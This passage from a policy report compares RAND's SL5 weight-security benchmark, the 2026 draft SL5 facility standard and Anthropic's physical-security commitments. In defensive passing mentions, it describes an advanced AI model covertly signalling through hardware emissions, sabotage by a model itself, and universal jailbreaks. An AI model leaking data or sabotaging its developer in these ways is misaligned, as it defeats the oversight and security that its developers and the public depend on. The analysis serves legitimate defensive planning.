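RAND offers two ways to store the weights at SL5. One is a network with no outside connections except for production-critical uses. RAND expects developers to use this network for training and for research that needs direct access to the weights. Several people must approve anything that leaves, and each disc or drive must be too small to hold a hundredth of the full model. No more than 50 gigabytes may leave per month. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 600 gigabytes a year, 12 times the suggested SL4 limit on network traffic. The two limits apply to different channels, and human review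 makes the SL5 transfers safer, but the numbers are not precise thresholds.

The other option is a new kind of hardware security module, large enough to hold and run a model without releasing its weights. RAND expects developers to use these devices for all production services and considers them far more robust than its other proposals, partly because they protect better against physical attack. In 2024, RAND knew of no existing implementation.

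RAND wants this device to have a tamperproof enclosure that conforms to "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", a level that does not exist. FIPS 140-3 is the US government standard for equipment that performs encryption, and it has four levels, according to the abstract of *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (Cooper and Schaffer, 2019). A 2007 draft proposed five levels, but NIST went back to four, according to its *FIPS 140-3, Revised Draft Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2009).

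RAND may have meant Level 4, the highest in FIPS 140-3, but its text is ambiguous. Utimaco's *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments*, a vendor's account, describes Level 4 as the only level designed for places where physical security can't be guaranteed. Modules at that level detect mechanical, chemical or physical intrusion and erase their sensitive data in response. RAND doubted that meeting the standard would be enough and recommended seeking advice from national security agencies.

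### Why the experts disagreed about SL4 and SL5

RAND's experts broadly agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2. At SL3 they differed over details, with some wanting slightly more security, some slightly less, and others a few additions or deletions. They disagreed more fundamentally over SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 was sufficient against all attackers, which would make the separate room and armed guards unnecessary, while others thought OC5 operations were unstoppable, in which case even the full SL5 benchmark would fail.

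The most controversial measures at these levels were those likely to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people authorized to access them falls sharply, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a reduction unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Experts also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which supporters considered extremely useful and compatible with legitimate work, and critics considered ineffective and very disruptive. The arithmetic for a public service at SL4 lends some support to the critics' claim about disruption, but it doesn't show whether the limits would prevent theft.

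The experts agreed more about which measures belonged at each level than about which of them provided most of the protection. Anyone with a limited budget therefore cannot tell from RAND's list which controls a facility could omit at the least risk.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found a similar division along professional lines in 2026. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that acoustic dampening, side-channel defenses and shielded facilities were necessary or worth the cost, while those from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential against state attackers. The study was small, with 20 workshop participants and eight interviews, and concerned protecting research methods rather than weights. But many of the disputed measures distinguish an SL5 building from an ordinary data center.

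Public evidence is unlikely to resolve the dispute. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. People with intelligence backgrounds may therefore be responding to cases their critics have never seen. Outsiders can't check those cases or tell how many would apply to a commercial data center. For a developer worried about state attacks, the absence of known emissions attacks on data centers is weak evidence that shielding is unnecessary.

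### SL5 since 2024

In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. RAND had excluded measures that needed novel research or whose feasibility was unknown, so the main obstacles were engineering and construction, including building hardware that did not yet exist.

Work has since begun on turning the benchmark into something a developer can build. Thiergart and colleagues published their draft SL5 standard in March 2026 and updated it on June 4. It contains 43 controls and aims for SL5 protection by 2028 or 2029. The first version focuses on facilities, hardware and staff because developers have to plan for these years ahead. The newsletter article *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that the SL5 Task Force has been doing research and building prototypes, and that Intelligence Security Lab is working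 on highly secure computing clusters.

These projects give SL5 a target date, but none of these sources describes a finished SL5 facility. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still expected that the highest level of protection for research methods would need isolated, hardened buildings, which would take years and might require coordination with the government.

RAND generally advises developers to implement one level well before spending heavily on the next, but long construction times complicate this advice. RAND makes an exception for developers that need to climb several levels within a few years, and advises them to start early on measures they can't complete quickly. A developer now choosing a site for a model that it expects will need SL5 protection would have to plan the building for SL5 even if its day-to-day security is still at SL2 or SL3.

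## Facility rules in the 2026 draft SL5 standard

For SL5, RAND refers developers to the ICD 705 specifications. These are meant for intelligence agencies, which have cleared staff and an accrediting official to approve each building. A private developer has neither, so the draft SL5 standard adapts the government's rules to a data center that a company builds, staffs and approves by itself.

### The Task Force and its overlay

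The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that began in March 2025. Thiergart put its size at about 40 people that May. According to *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a core team now leads a technical group of 100, including security engineers from frontier developers, government security specialists and colocation operators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists working groups on machine, network, software, supply chain and personnel security, but none on physical security. The lack of a physical security group may help explain why the facility rules borrow heavily from ICD 705.

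The draft adopts RAND's OC5 attacker, which has 1,000 experts and a $1 billion budget. The Task Force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. A developer can write a new visitor policy in six months but can't rebuild a data hall around running computers. *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile by the AI safety training program MATS, says her team is building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier developers.

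Most of the draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security controls. Many of the catalog's controls contain blanks for each organization to fill in. For example, one control requires entry vestibules at locations the organization chooses, and the overlay specifies every entrance to and exit from a Red Zone. Thiergart and colleagues chose this form partly so that organizations that already follow the catalog can see what SL5 adds.

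Only three of the 43 controls belong to the catalog's physical security family. They cover unescorted access, entry vestibules and emissions. The rules on cables and shielded racks appear under communications and procurement. No control in the catalog closely matches the rules for building construction, so a separate chapter, the SL5 Task Force's *ICD 705 Facility Requirements*, covers walls, shielding and alarms.

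The overlay is deliberately incomplete. The full version will build on Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold information classified up to Secret. The lack of a rule on guards, for instance, doesn't mean an SL5 site could do without them. The text is still at version 0.1, and the June update did not change the facility rules.

NIST did not write the overlay, and its own work doesn't yet cover the same topics. NIST's July draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), covers the computing environment. NIST left the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling systems, and the staff to a related initiative, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

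### From the fence to the Red Zone

The outermost requirement is "security in depth", which means layers of control that raise the chance of detecting an intruder before they reach the hardened area. The SL5 Task Force suggests a perimeter fence, access controls on the building, and controlled areas around the hardened area, but sets no minimum number of layers.

The government's rules are more definite. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires at least one measure from a list that includes a fenced compound with a controlled gate, so most hyperscale campuses would probably qualify. A controlled building or alarmed offices around the SCIF would also count, but whoever owns the SCIF must then manage those controls or have a formal agreement about them. A developer that relied on a cloud provider's lobby and badge readers would need such an agreement.

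The hardened area is called a Red Zone. Any system with network access to protected information, meaning the covered models and their associated secrets, must be inside one. A researcher's workstation in San Francisco therefore needs a Red Zone if it connects to the protected network in a Texas data center. So does a provider's remote control room if staff there manage the servers over that network.

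Black Zones are areas with no network path to the protected information. They can be in the same building as a Red Zone, and the facility rules do not forbid a provider from putting other customers in a Black Zone. The draft therefore does not explicitly require a single-tenant facility.

Inside the Red Zone, the machines that work directly with the weights form a Weight Enclave. This part of the network runs only approved code, and hardware limits how much data can leave it. The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* confines each enclave to a single facility. Enclaves at different facilities can't have a direct network connection, so staff must move large amounts of data between them on encrypted drives. The Task Force acknowledges that training one model across distant sites may be infeasible under this rule.

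The rule doesn't specify whether "facility" means a single building or a whole campus, which could decide the layout of a gigawatt campus. If it means the campus, an enclave could extend across several halls, with protected cables between them. If it means a single building, a developer couldn't train one model across neighboring halls over ordinary high-speed links.

The protected network also has no external connections and no publicly accessible components. It supports training, research and the developer's internal use of its models. A developer that serves the same weights to the public would need an additional design for that service.

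### Walls, doors and cables

The Red Zone's walls, floor and ceiling must form a barrier with no gaps. The draft doesn't specify materials, but the National Counterintelligence and Security Center suggests wall designs for SCIFs. The lightest has three layers of five-eighths-inch plasterboard on metal or wooden studs, with sound-absorbing fill and sealed edges. It is acceptable for several kinds of SCIF, including one that stores classified material in the open, provided the site has outer layers of security. Without those layers, an open-storage SCIF needs a wall reinforced with steel mesh or plywood.

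An intruder with a power saw, like the robbers at the Chicago colocation site, could cut through plasterboard quickly, so the wall is adequate only if the outer layers and alarms bring guards in time. An existing wall of brick, concrete or cinder block can also qualify if it is equally strong, which would help an operator convert a data hall.

The draft requires sound insulation around every Red Zone that meets the government's Sound Group 3 or 4 rating. This goes further than ICD 705, which has no acoustic requirement for closed storage areas where nobody discusses secrets. Insulation is useful around a room where researchers talk, but less obviously so around a hall full of loud machines.

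The draft prohibits windows unless a safety code requires them, in which case they must stay shut and block radio and optical signals. Ducts, power lines and fire-suppression pipes must not create gaps in the barrier. Liquid cooling makes this harder because coolant pipes must also pass through the barrier. Every entrance needs a vestibule with multi-factor authentication, sensors that detect someone following an authorized person in, and two interlocking doors, so that one stays shut while the other is open. The rule makes no exception for deliveries, so the entrance for new racks would presumably need a vestibule large enough to hold a rack.

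Cables that carry Weight Enclave traffic out of the Red Zone must run through a protected distribution system, which uses hardened conduit and alarms to prevent tapping. SCIF rules usually require this only for unencrypted traffic, but the draft requires it for encrypted traffic too. This could stop an attacker from recording encrypted data and decrypting it once they obtain the key. The SL5 Task Force describes the system as a measure for nearby connections, although the rule covers all enclave traffic that leaves the Red Zone. Such conduit is practical between halls on the same campus but seems impractical between sites in different states.

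Traffic between facilities must also pass through two encryption devices in series, each from a different supplier. An attacker who found a flaw in one device would still have to defeat the other.

### Shielding the room and the rack

Every Red Zone must have radio shielding. It must also have conditioned power, which prevents an attacker from inferring secrets from fluctuations on the power line. All equipment must use wired connections, and the zone cannot contain wireless devices, cameras, microphones or video-conferencing equipment.

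For a government SCIF, a certified TEMPEST specialist reviews the plans and decides whether the building needs countermeasures. The specialist can consult classified threat lists and may conclude that the distance to the fence already weakens the signals enough. The draft SL5 standard requires shielding in every Red Zone, but its facility rules don't appoint anyone to make these technical decisions.

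The facility rules also give little guidance on how strong the room's shielding should be. The draft refers to a government memorandum, TEMPEST/1-92, whose full title describes it as laboratory test requirements for compromising emanations. Judging by that title, it would be more useful for testing equipment than for designing walls.

Within a Weight Enclave, systems that process protected models must sit in shielded racks that reduce radio emissions by 100 decibels from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, or in an equivalent enclosure. That reduction leaves one ten-billionth of the signal's power. The 100-decibel figure comes from NSA 94-106, a National Security Agency specification for shielded enclosures.

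According to Thiergart and colleagues, shielding the racks as well as the room provides a second barrier if the room's shielding fails, and it separates systems within the room. The draft also raises the possibility that an advanced AI model could vary its hardware's emissions to send out a covert message. Guards and vestibules wouldn't prevent this, because the model would already be inside the Red Zone.

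Buyers may struggle to work out what they need. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, an article in *In Compliance Magazine*, reported growing industry confusion over SCIF requirements. The draft relies on the two documents that the article said designers cite most, the ICD 705 technical specification and NSA 94-106.

### Five minutes or fifteen

Red Zones need alarm sensors at every entry point and motion detectors inside. The draft copies the government's response times of 5 minutes for open storage and 15 minutes for closed storage. In closed storage, staff lock the secrets in government-approved containers before leaving the room empty, while in open storage the secrets remain accessible outside such containers. NAVFAC (2022), from the US Navy's construction command, includes computer hard drives among the materials that belong in containers at a closed-storage site.

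Open storage, with its 5-minute limit, is the closest match for a running server hall. The hall doesn't fit the definition of closed storage, because operators can't put the drives of a working server in a safe at the end of a shift. Keeping encrypted drives in a locked rack isn't equivalent to closed storage, because the rack isn't a government-approved container and the servers have to decrypt the weights to run the model.

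The government also has a category for sites with continuous operation, which NAVFAC defines as staffed and operated around the clock. A data center may not qualify, because its night staff could be in a nearby office while the hall is empty. The draft gives no response time for this category.

Outer layers of security could extend the response-time limit to 15 minutes. *ICS 705-1*, the standard that accompanies the directive, permits slower responses and lighter construction at sites in the United States that have such layers. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires the accrediting official to approve this. The draft includes the outer layers but doesn't say whether they extend the response time. If it inherits the government's rule, a company officer could allow a response time of 15 minutes instead of 5 for the same hall.

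The extra ten minutes could matter because a thief with access to the unencrypted weights would need about 17 minutes to copy a 1-terabyte model at 1 gigabyte per second, but less than 5 minutes at 3.5 gigabytes per second. Pulling out a few drives would be even faster, although the thief would then need the decryption key.

A 5-minute limit also affects where guards are stationed. The 875-acre Abilene campus would be almost 2 kilometers on each side if it were square, and responders would still have to get through the vestibule after reaching the building, so a single guardhouse at the main gate might not be enough. The facility rules don't specify how many responders are required or whether they should be armed.

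### Who may enter

The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the people entrusted with the weights. Only people with SenL-5 clearance may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors' engineers and employees at SenL-4, needs continuous escort by someone with SenL-5 clearance, and staff must log everything the escorted person does.

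Unlike RAND's SL4 benchmark, which bars third parties, the draft lets outsiders in under escort, so a provider's technician could still replace a failed part. It isn't clear whether the technician would count as one of the two authorized people. If not, each repair would require two people with SenL-5 clearance as well as the technician, which would add to the cost of escorts.

"At all times" is ambiguous too. It could mean that two people must be in every Red Zone day and night, or only that nobody may be there alone. The first reading would bring a server hall closer to meeting the government's definition of continuous operation.

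Candidates for every level fill in a disclosure form modeled on the US government's security clearance questionnaire. At SenL-4 and SenL-5, investigators also interview the candidate and their references. The employer repeats the screening every 13 months at SenL-5, or sooner if monitoring raises concerns. That interval is longer than the six months in RAND's SL3 benchmark, but the draft compensates with intensive monitoring of what SenL-5 staff do on the most sensitive systems.

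### What the draft changes in ICD 705

The draft uses private vetting in place of a government clearance, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge its limits. A company can use only sources that private employers may lawfully consult, while a hostile state may have spent years preparing a recruit's background. The draft suggests that developers may need government help, through classified contracts, information sharing or new laws. It does not yet settle how to screen people who aren't US citizens, or how much monitoring is feasible under state laws in California and Illinois.

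The other major change concerns who approves the building. For a government SCIF, the accrediting official approves the design concept, the construction security plan and the final design before work starts. A separate site security manager carries out the requirements, inspects the work and reports violations to the accrediting official within three business days. An official who wants to depart from a standard requests a waiver from the head of the intelligence agency or a designee.

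Under the draft, the company's chief security officer or site security manager acts as the accreditor. If a company chooses the site security manager, the person responsible for carrying out the rules also decides whether the site meets them. The Task Force questions whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. The rule also doesn't specify whether the accreditor for a rented building should work for the developer or the cloud provider.

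The draft's summary of ICD 705 leaves out construction security, which could be a serious problem on a campus where thousands of workers are still building. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires an approved security plan before anyone awards the construction contract. It recommends hiring US companies that employ US citizens, and suggests identity checks and random searches at the site entrance. During renovations, barriers must keep construction workers away from the areas in use. These rules could apply through the draft's general reference to ICD 705, but a developer who reads only the draft could sign a building contract before learning of them.

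### Why sabotage changes the requirements

The draft requires only "an applicable subset" of ICD 705. The SL5 Task Force says which parts apply depends on whether the developer is concerned only about theft of weights and encryption keys, or also about sabotage, theft of research methods and threats from autonomous AI systems.

ICD 705 exists to protect information. The government's technical specification lists its purposes as guarding against emissions, accidental disclosure and undetected entry. A fully compliant SCIF could therefore still lose power if someone wrecked the electrical equipment outside its walls. A developer worried only about theft can treat a power failure mainly as an interruption, but one that is also worried about sabotage would also need to protect the substation, chillers and coolant pipes, even though they hold no secrets.

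Some of the draft's choices conflict. For example, the encryption devices on links between sites stop all traffic when they fail, which keeps data secret but lets a saboteur easily cut a link by making a device fail. The draft lists backup arrangements for these devices as an unsolved problem.

Protecting research methods makes sound insulation more important, particularly around offices and meeting rooms.

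The draft doesn't match each ICD 705 rule to the threats that call for it. Two companies could therefore both claim to follow the applicable subset while building different facilities, and a customer would need to ask which threats each had considered. The Task Force thinks SL5 may need an updated ICD 705 and additional rules for AI data centers. The problem extends beyond SCIF rules, since the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, found that the most common security standards were not designed for AI training.

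### Open questions about the building

The draft leaves four physical questions unanswered that could affect a building's plans:

- **Emissions zones:** Which TEMPEST zone should apply to a Red Zone? Zoning takes account of how much a signal weakens before it reaches a place where an eavesdropper could pick it up. A hall deep inside a campus might need less shielding than an office on a city street.
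- **Shared power, cooling and fire suppression:** How far should separate Red Zones isolate these systems from one another? Several halls on one campus may depend on the same electrical equipment and chillers. Separating them would reduce the damage from sabotage and might close off routes for leaked signals, but it would require duplicate equipment.
- **Rack shielding:** Do racks need the full 100 decibels, or would a lower figure do? Each rack needs openings for power, data and coolant, all of which the shielding has to accommodate. The answer would affect the design of every rack in a Weight Enclave.
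- **Separation of Weight Enclaves:** Does an enclave need its own racks, its own room or its own building? Racks would let it share a hall with the rest of the protected network, whereas a separate building would have to be in the site plan from the start.

The Task Force left these questions open in both the March and June editions. Leaving them open is awkward for a standard that concentrates on decisions developers can't postpone. A developer that starts building now has to choose its own answers, and a later version could make those choices inadequate or needlessly expensive. On a new campus, the safest assumption would be that the enclaves need separate buildings, but an existing site may not have room for them.

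### More precise than RAND in some places

The draft is easier to build from than RAND's SL5 benchmark, but it isn't more precise on every point.

| Subject | RAND's SL5 benchmark (2024) | Draft SL5 standard (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Protection equivalent to Top Secret/SCI; refers to ICD 705 | Red Zones with continuous walls, sound insulation and no ordinary windows |
| Emissions | Covered by the Top Secret/SCI requirement | Shielded rooms, plus 100-decibel racks in Weight Enclaves |
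| Guards | Multiple armed guards at all times | Alarm response in 5 or 15 minutes; no number of guards |
| Entry | Nobody alone with the system | Two authorized people present; interlocking doors; escorts for everyone below SenL-5 |
| Hardware inspections | Every device on the isolated network, for example weekly | Critical hardware before first use and "periodically thereafter" |
| Outgoing data | At most 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network | A hardware limit, with no figure yet |

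An architect could start to draw a Red Zone from the draft, but would need the government's specifications to do so from RAND's benchmark. For inspecting a finished site, RAND's benchmark is clearer about guards, hardware inspections and outgoing data. The two documents work better together, especially since the draft covers only part of what SL5 will eventually require.

RAND has since proposed a narrower kind of SL5 facility in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026). These facilities would only run trained models, and data could cross certain boundaries in only one direction. RAND concluded that developers could build them now with proven technology, whereas in 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. The design depends on fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.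 It wouldn't suit the training and research that the Task Force's draft is meant to support, because staff doing that work have to change the code constantly.

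## What AI developers have promised about physical security

RAND's benchmarks and the draft SL5 standard are not binding. AI developers set out their own commitments in frontier safety policies, public documents that describe the precautions a company will take as its models become more dangerous.

In these policies, developers promise both results, for instance that criminal gangs won't be able to steal the weights, and specific controls, such as searching a building for hidden devices every month. Controls are much easier to check than results, because an inspector can visit the site. But the result is what matters, and a site can have every promised control and still have its weights stolen.

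### Anthropic's ASL-2 and ASL-3 standards

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required the next level up for any model that crossed a capability threshold.

The ASL-2 security standard aims to "likely thwart most opportunistic attackers", nearly the same words that RAND uses for SL2. Its only text on physical security is one sentence under the heading "Offices", which calls for visitor logs and restrictions to protect what is on site. The standard also limits storage of the weights to approved systems and requires regular reviews of vendors' security. It has no separate rule for data centers that Anthropic rents, so they would presumably fall under the vendor reviews.

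ASL-3 promises that Anthropic will be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard lists the attackers it covers:

- hacktivists, criminal hackers, organized cybercrime groups and terrorist organizations
- corporate espionage teams
- Anthropic's own employees, with exceptions
- state-sponsored programs that use broad, untargeted techniques

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes state programs that specifically target the company and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Anthropic therefore makes no promise under ASL-3 about the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop.

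The standard is much less specific about controls. It lists "physical security" as an expected measure, alongside encryption, cloud security and limits on access to the weights, but gives no further detail about it. A separate clause requires Anthropic to document how its models will meet the same criteria in a partner's environment, which would include a cloud provider's data center.

### More than 100 controls

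Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It could not rule out that the model needed this level of protection, but had not determined that it did. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a selection of more than 100 new security controls. The physical ones are layered office security, monitoring, guest management and secure destruction of storage media.

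The threat model behind these controls also focuses on offices. Anthropic considered physical attacks in which someone breaks into an office to steal devices or plant surveillance equipment, or coerces an employee. It classified attacks on cloud providers as supply chain risks. This classification suits a company that rents its computing, but it leaves the physical protection of the servers largely to the provider.

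Partners that host the models must have equivalent security controls. Anthropic names nine, including penetration testing, audit logs, logical separation (keeping customers apart in software) and protections against insider threats. The list isn't exhaustive, but it doesn't include guards, locked doors or searches for devices.

An earlier Anthropic plan was more specific about buildings. In October 2024, the company planned to search its premises for surveillance devices, sweep them regularly for intruders and hire people to test its physical defenses, according to its policy history page (Anthropic, 2026). RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for similar measures. But the plan was non-binding and set no schedule, and NBC Miami reported that the device sweeps applied to offices. The activation report does not mention the sweeps, but it omits many controls, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic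 carried them out.

As part of its ASL-3 commitments, Anthropic expected to need 5 to 10 percent of its employees in security or closely related jobs. The share in May 2025 was 5.2 percent, which met the target, but staffing levels are weak evidence of whether a thief could reach a server.

### Limits on outgoing data

One of Anthropic's new controls, egress bandwidth control, limits how fast data can leave the secure environments that hold the weights. Anthropic considers this control uncommon. Like RAND's limits on outgoing data, it relies on the weights being so large that they would take a long time to send at a limited rate. Security systems can also block traffic that looks unusual.

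A lower limit on outbound data gives the security team more time to notice a theft. An attacker could send out a 1-terabyte model in about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, but would need about three months at 1 megabit per second. Anthropic described its first limits as preliminary and did not publish a figure. It expected them to become low enough over time that an attacker would struggle to remove the weights undetected, even after compromising much of the surrounding system.

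Someone in the data hall can bypass the limit by carrying a drive out, and the limit does little to protect an encryption key. It is therefore strong against remote theft of the whole file but much weaker against a remote attacker working with someone in the building.

Anthropic's two-party control has a similar gap. An employee who wants access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission is temporary. This resembles two-person integrity, but it covers only requests made through software. A technician who opens a server to replace a part makes no such request, so whether a second person watches depends only on the provider's rules.

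Anthropic expects that it may eventually have to move weights to airgapped networks, which have no connection to other networks. It regards the bandwidth limits as a step toward that move.

### The insider exclusion

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard by amending a footnote on May 14, 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3. The earlier footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the amended version excludes all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

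The footnote defines a sophisticated insider as any insider, regardless of skill, who has continuing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. ASL-3 covers basic insiders, who have no such access, but excludes sophisticated insiders, who could steal the weights most easily.

ASL-3 is weaker than RAND's SL3 on insider threats, despite the matching number. SL3 is meant to cover insiders with significant access, so a developer that meets ASL-3 as written could still fail SL3.

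The version history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change. The weapons threat behind ASL-3 involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic thought that a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, was more likely than theft to lead to this. It also argued that employees added little to the risk because few would be capable of stealing the weights. For models that can automate entry-level research, it was mainly worried about sabotage by the model itself, which doesn't require theft.

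The argument about numbers is the weakest part of this, because one thief could give many people an unguarded model by publishing the weights. The comparison with jailbreaks is more persuasive, since people outside Anthropic can find jailbreaks. But it only shows that theft was the smaller of two risks in 2025. It would not justify the same exclusion for a model that a state wanted to steal.

### Are a cloud provider's staff insiders?

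In November 2025, Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that a developer's weights can be no more secure than the company that hosts them. Habryka runs LessWrong, the online forum where the post appeared.

Habryka argued that Anthropic was probably in breach of its policy. Under ASL-3, Anthropic had promised to resist corporate espionage teams, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have a strong interest in a competitor's model. If a senior executive at one of them approved a theft, the company's own team would have almost unlimited physical access to the servers. Habryka believed that current data center hardware couldn't withstand this.

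Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely. He estimated a chance of about 6 percent that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk in the following year. Max Hodak, an entrepreneur who debated him, thought even that was far too high, because the theft would almost certainly be a felony and would permanently damage the company. Habryka replied that executives sometimes commit felonies under pressure, and that ASL-3 lists types of attacker regardless of how motivated they are. Even an improbable attack can therefore show that the promise is too broad.

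Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, responded that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He would not discuss specific partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, considered the scenario out of scope. He argued that people with legitimate access form a natural category, regardless of which company employs them, and doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners.

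Habryka objected that almost nobody would read "insider" to include another company's staff, and the standard's wording mostly supports him. The footnote defining the two kinds of insider is attached to the phrase "internal employees", and a technician at Amazon is not an internal employee of Anthropic. The list of covered attackers also makes no exception for espionage teams at companies that host the weights.

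Other parts of the text favor Anthropic. The definition of a sophisticated insider refers to "systems that process model weights" rather than to the weights themselves, and this fits a data center technician fairly well. The activation report also requires partners to protect against insider threats, which suggests that Anthropic considers partners' staff to be insiders of some kind.

Karnofsky later read the exclusion more narrowly, saying he had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people authorized to access the weights and wasn't sure why the footnote was worded differently. On his reading, ASL-3 still covers the threat from a partner's employee who can reach the machines but isn't authorized to access the weights, and his impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such people. This reading implies a stronger promise than the exclusion alone would suggest, and it makes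 the quality of the partner's controls more important.

Another participant defended those controls, arguing that standing next to a server doesn't give anyone access to the data on it. The participant cited the Nitro System, which AWS designed so that its staff have no way to log in to customers' data. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections. The TEE.fail attack, disclosed a month before his post, supports the general point, although it targeted Intel and AMD processors and doesn't show that Nitro would fail.

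Habryka interprets the wording of the commitment better, but neither he nor Anthropic has established whether the weights were vulnerable. He infers that they were from what is publicly known about the hardware, while Anthropic bases its assurance on vetting that it hasn't published. Under ASL-3, Anthropic also promises protection against "most attackers", so it isn't clear that failing to stop one unlikely attacker would break that promise.

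The dispute over who counts as an insider matters less to a customer worried about states. ASL-3 excludes state programs that specifically target Anthropic, and gives "insider compromise" as an example of such targeting. It therefore doesn't promise protection against a technician recruited by a foreign intelligence service, whether or not the technician counts as an insider.

### What the 2026 policy attaches to automated AI research

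Karnofsky said during the dispute that the policy's level of detail was probably a mistake. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on July 8. Anthropic now uses ASLs only to describe its current protections. For more capable models, Anthropic found lists of controls "overly rigid" and prefers to state what a developer should be able to argue about the risk.

The new policy also separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to carry out its plans whatever its competitors do, but will not commit to following the recommendations on its own. It reasons that a developer that pauses to improve its defenses may let less careful rivals take the lead.

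This separation matters most at the threshold for automated AI research. A developer reaches it in either of two ways:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
- It observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, with further acceleration likely.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

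The industry recommendation at this point is that a developer should be able to argue strongly that theft of its weights, even by top-tier states, won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". In RAND's benchmark, SL4 requires at least a separate room for the servers and no access for third parties. The developer's argument must also cover malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive.

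Anthropic's own plan at the same threshold contains no SL4 commitment and no physical control. The measures it promises are worthwhile, but none would require changing who can enter a data hall. On security, it promises research projects on defending against the world's best-resourced attackers, and detailed monitoring of its internal AI development. It also promises to publish reports on the risks, with at least one outside reviewer.

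Anthropic's 2025 policy was stricter than the later one, which only recommends protecting weights from theft by states. The 2025 policy required at least the ASL-4 security standard for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI development. That standard would have protected the weights from states, but Anthropic had not yet written it in full. The policies' thresholds also differ, since the 2025 threshold depended on what a model could do, while the later one can be met by expectation alone.

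The recommendation could still become binding. If Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company promises to delay development until it can make a strong safety argument along the recommended lines. If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can already make such arguments, it promises to match or exceed their overall protection. Both promises depend on Anthropic's judgment of other companies, so outsiders would struggle to tell when either applies.

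### A data center goal for July 2027

Anthropic publishes its more concrete aims in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. On October 19, 2026, Anthropic (2026) added data center physical security to a broad program of security improvements due by July 1, 2027. It said physical security mattered more as it built its own data centers and used more bare-metal servers, which run without a cloud provider's usual software layer.

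The addition shifts attention from offices to the buildings that hold most copies of the weights. But the target date is almost eight months after Anthropic reported reaching the research threshold. The company also aims to achieve only "a strong majority" of the improvements in the program, so it could meet the overall goal without finishing all the physical work. The policy describes roadmap goals as public targets rather than firm commitments.

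Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a separate plan to build a very small prototype of the company's main systems under extreme security, with isolated networks and "commensurate physical security controls". In May, Anthropic delayed the first phase by four and a half months to free up staff for the broader program, and said it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

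By October, Anthropic considered the prototype broadly achieved. It had spent most of its effort measuring how much isolation would slow down its work, and had not concentrated on the physical controls, "in favor of other work". It had also listed the controls it would need, begun introducing them, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. These plans will need the physical work that the prototype left out, because an isolated network in an ordinary building would still be exposed to anyone who can reach the machines.

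Anthropic's commitments vary widely in the attackers they address and in how much they include about buildings:

| Commitment | Attackers | RAND level cited | Physical measures named | Servers hosted by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-2 (2025 text) | Most opportunistic attackers | None | Visitor logs and restrictions in offices | Regular reviews of vendors' security |
| ASL-3 (after May 2025) | Criminals, corporate espionage teams, untargeted state operations, insiders without access to systems that process weights | None, though it lists RAND's study as guidance | Office security, guest management, monitoring, destruction of media | Same criteria; partners need equivalent controls |
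| Own plan for automated AI research (2026) | Research on resisting the best-resourced attackers | None | None | No separate rule |
| Industry recommendation for automated AI research (2026) | States and insiders with the highest access | Roughly SL4 | None beyond what SL4 implies | No separate rule |
| Roadmap goal for July 2027 | Attempts to compromise weights or training | None | Data center physical security | Anthropic's own data centers prompted the goal |

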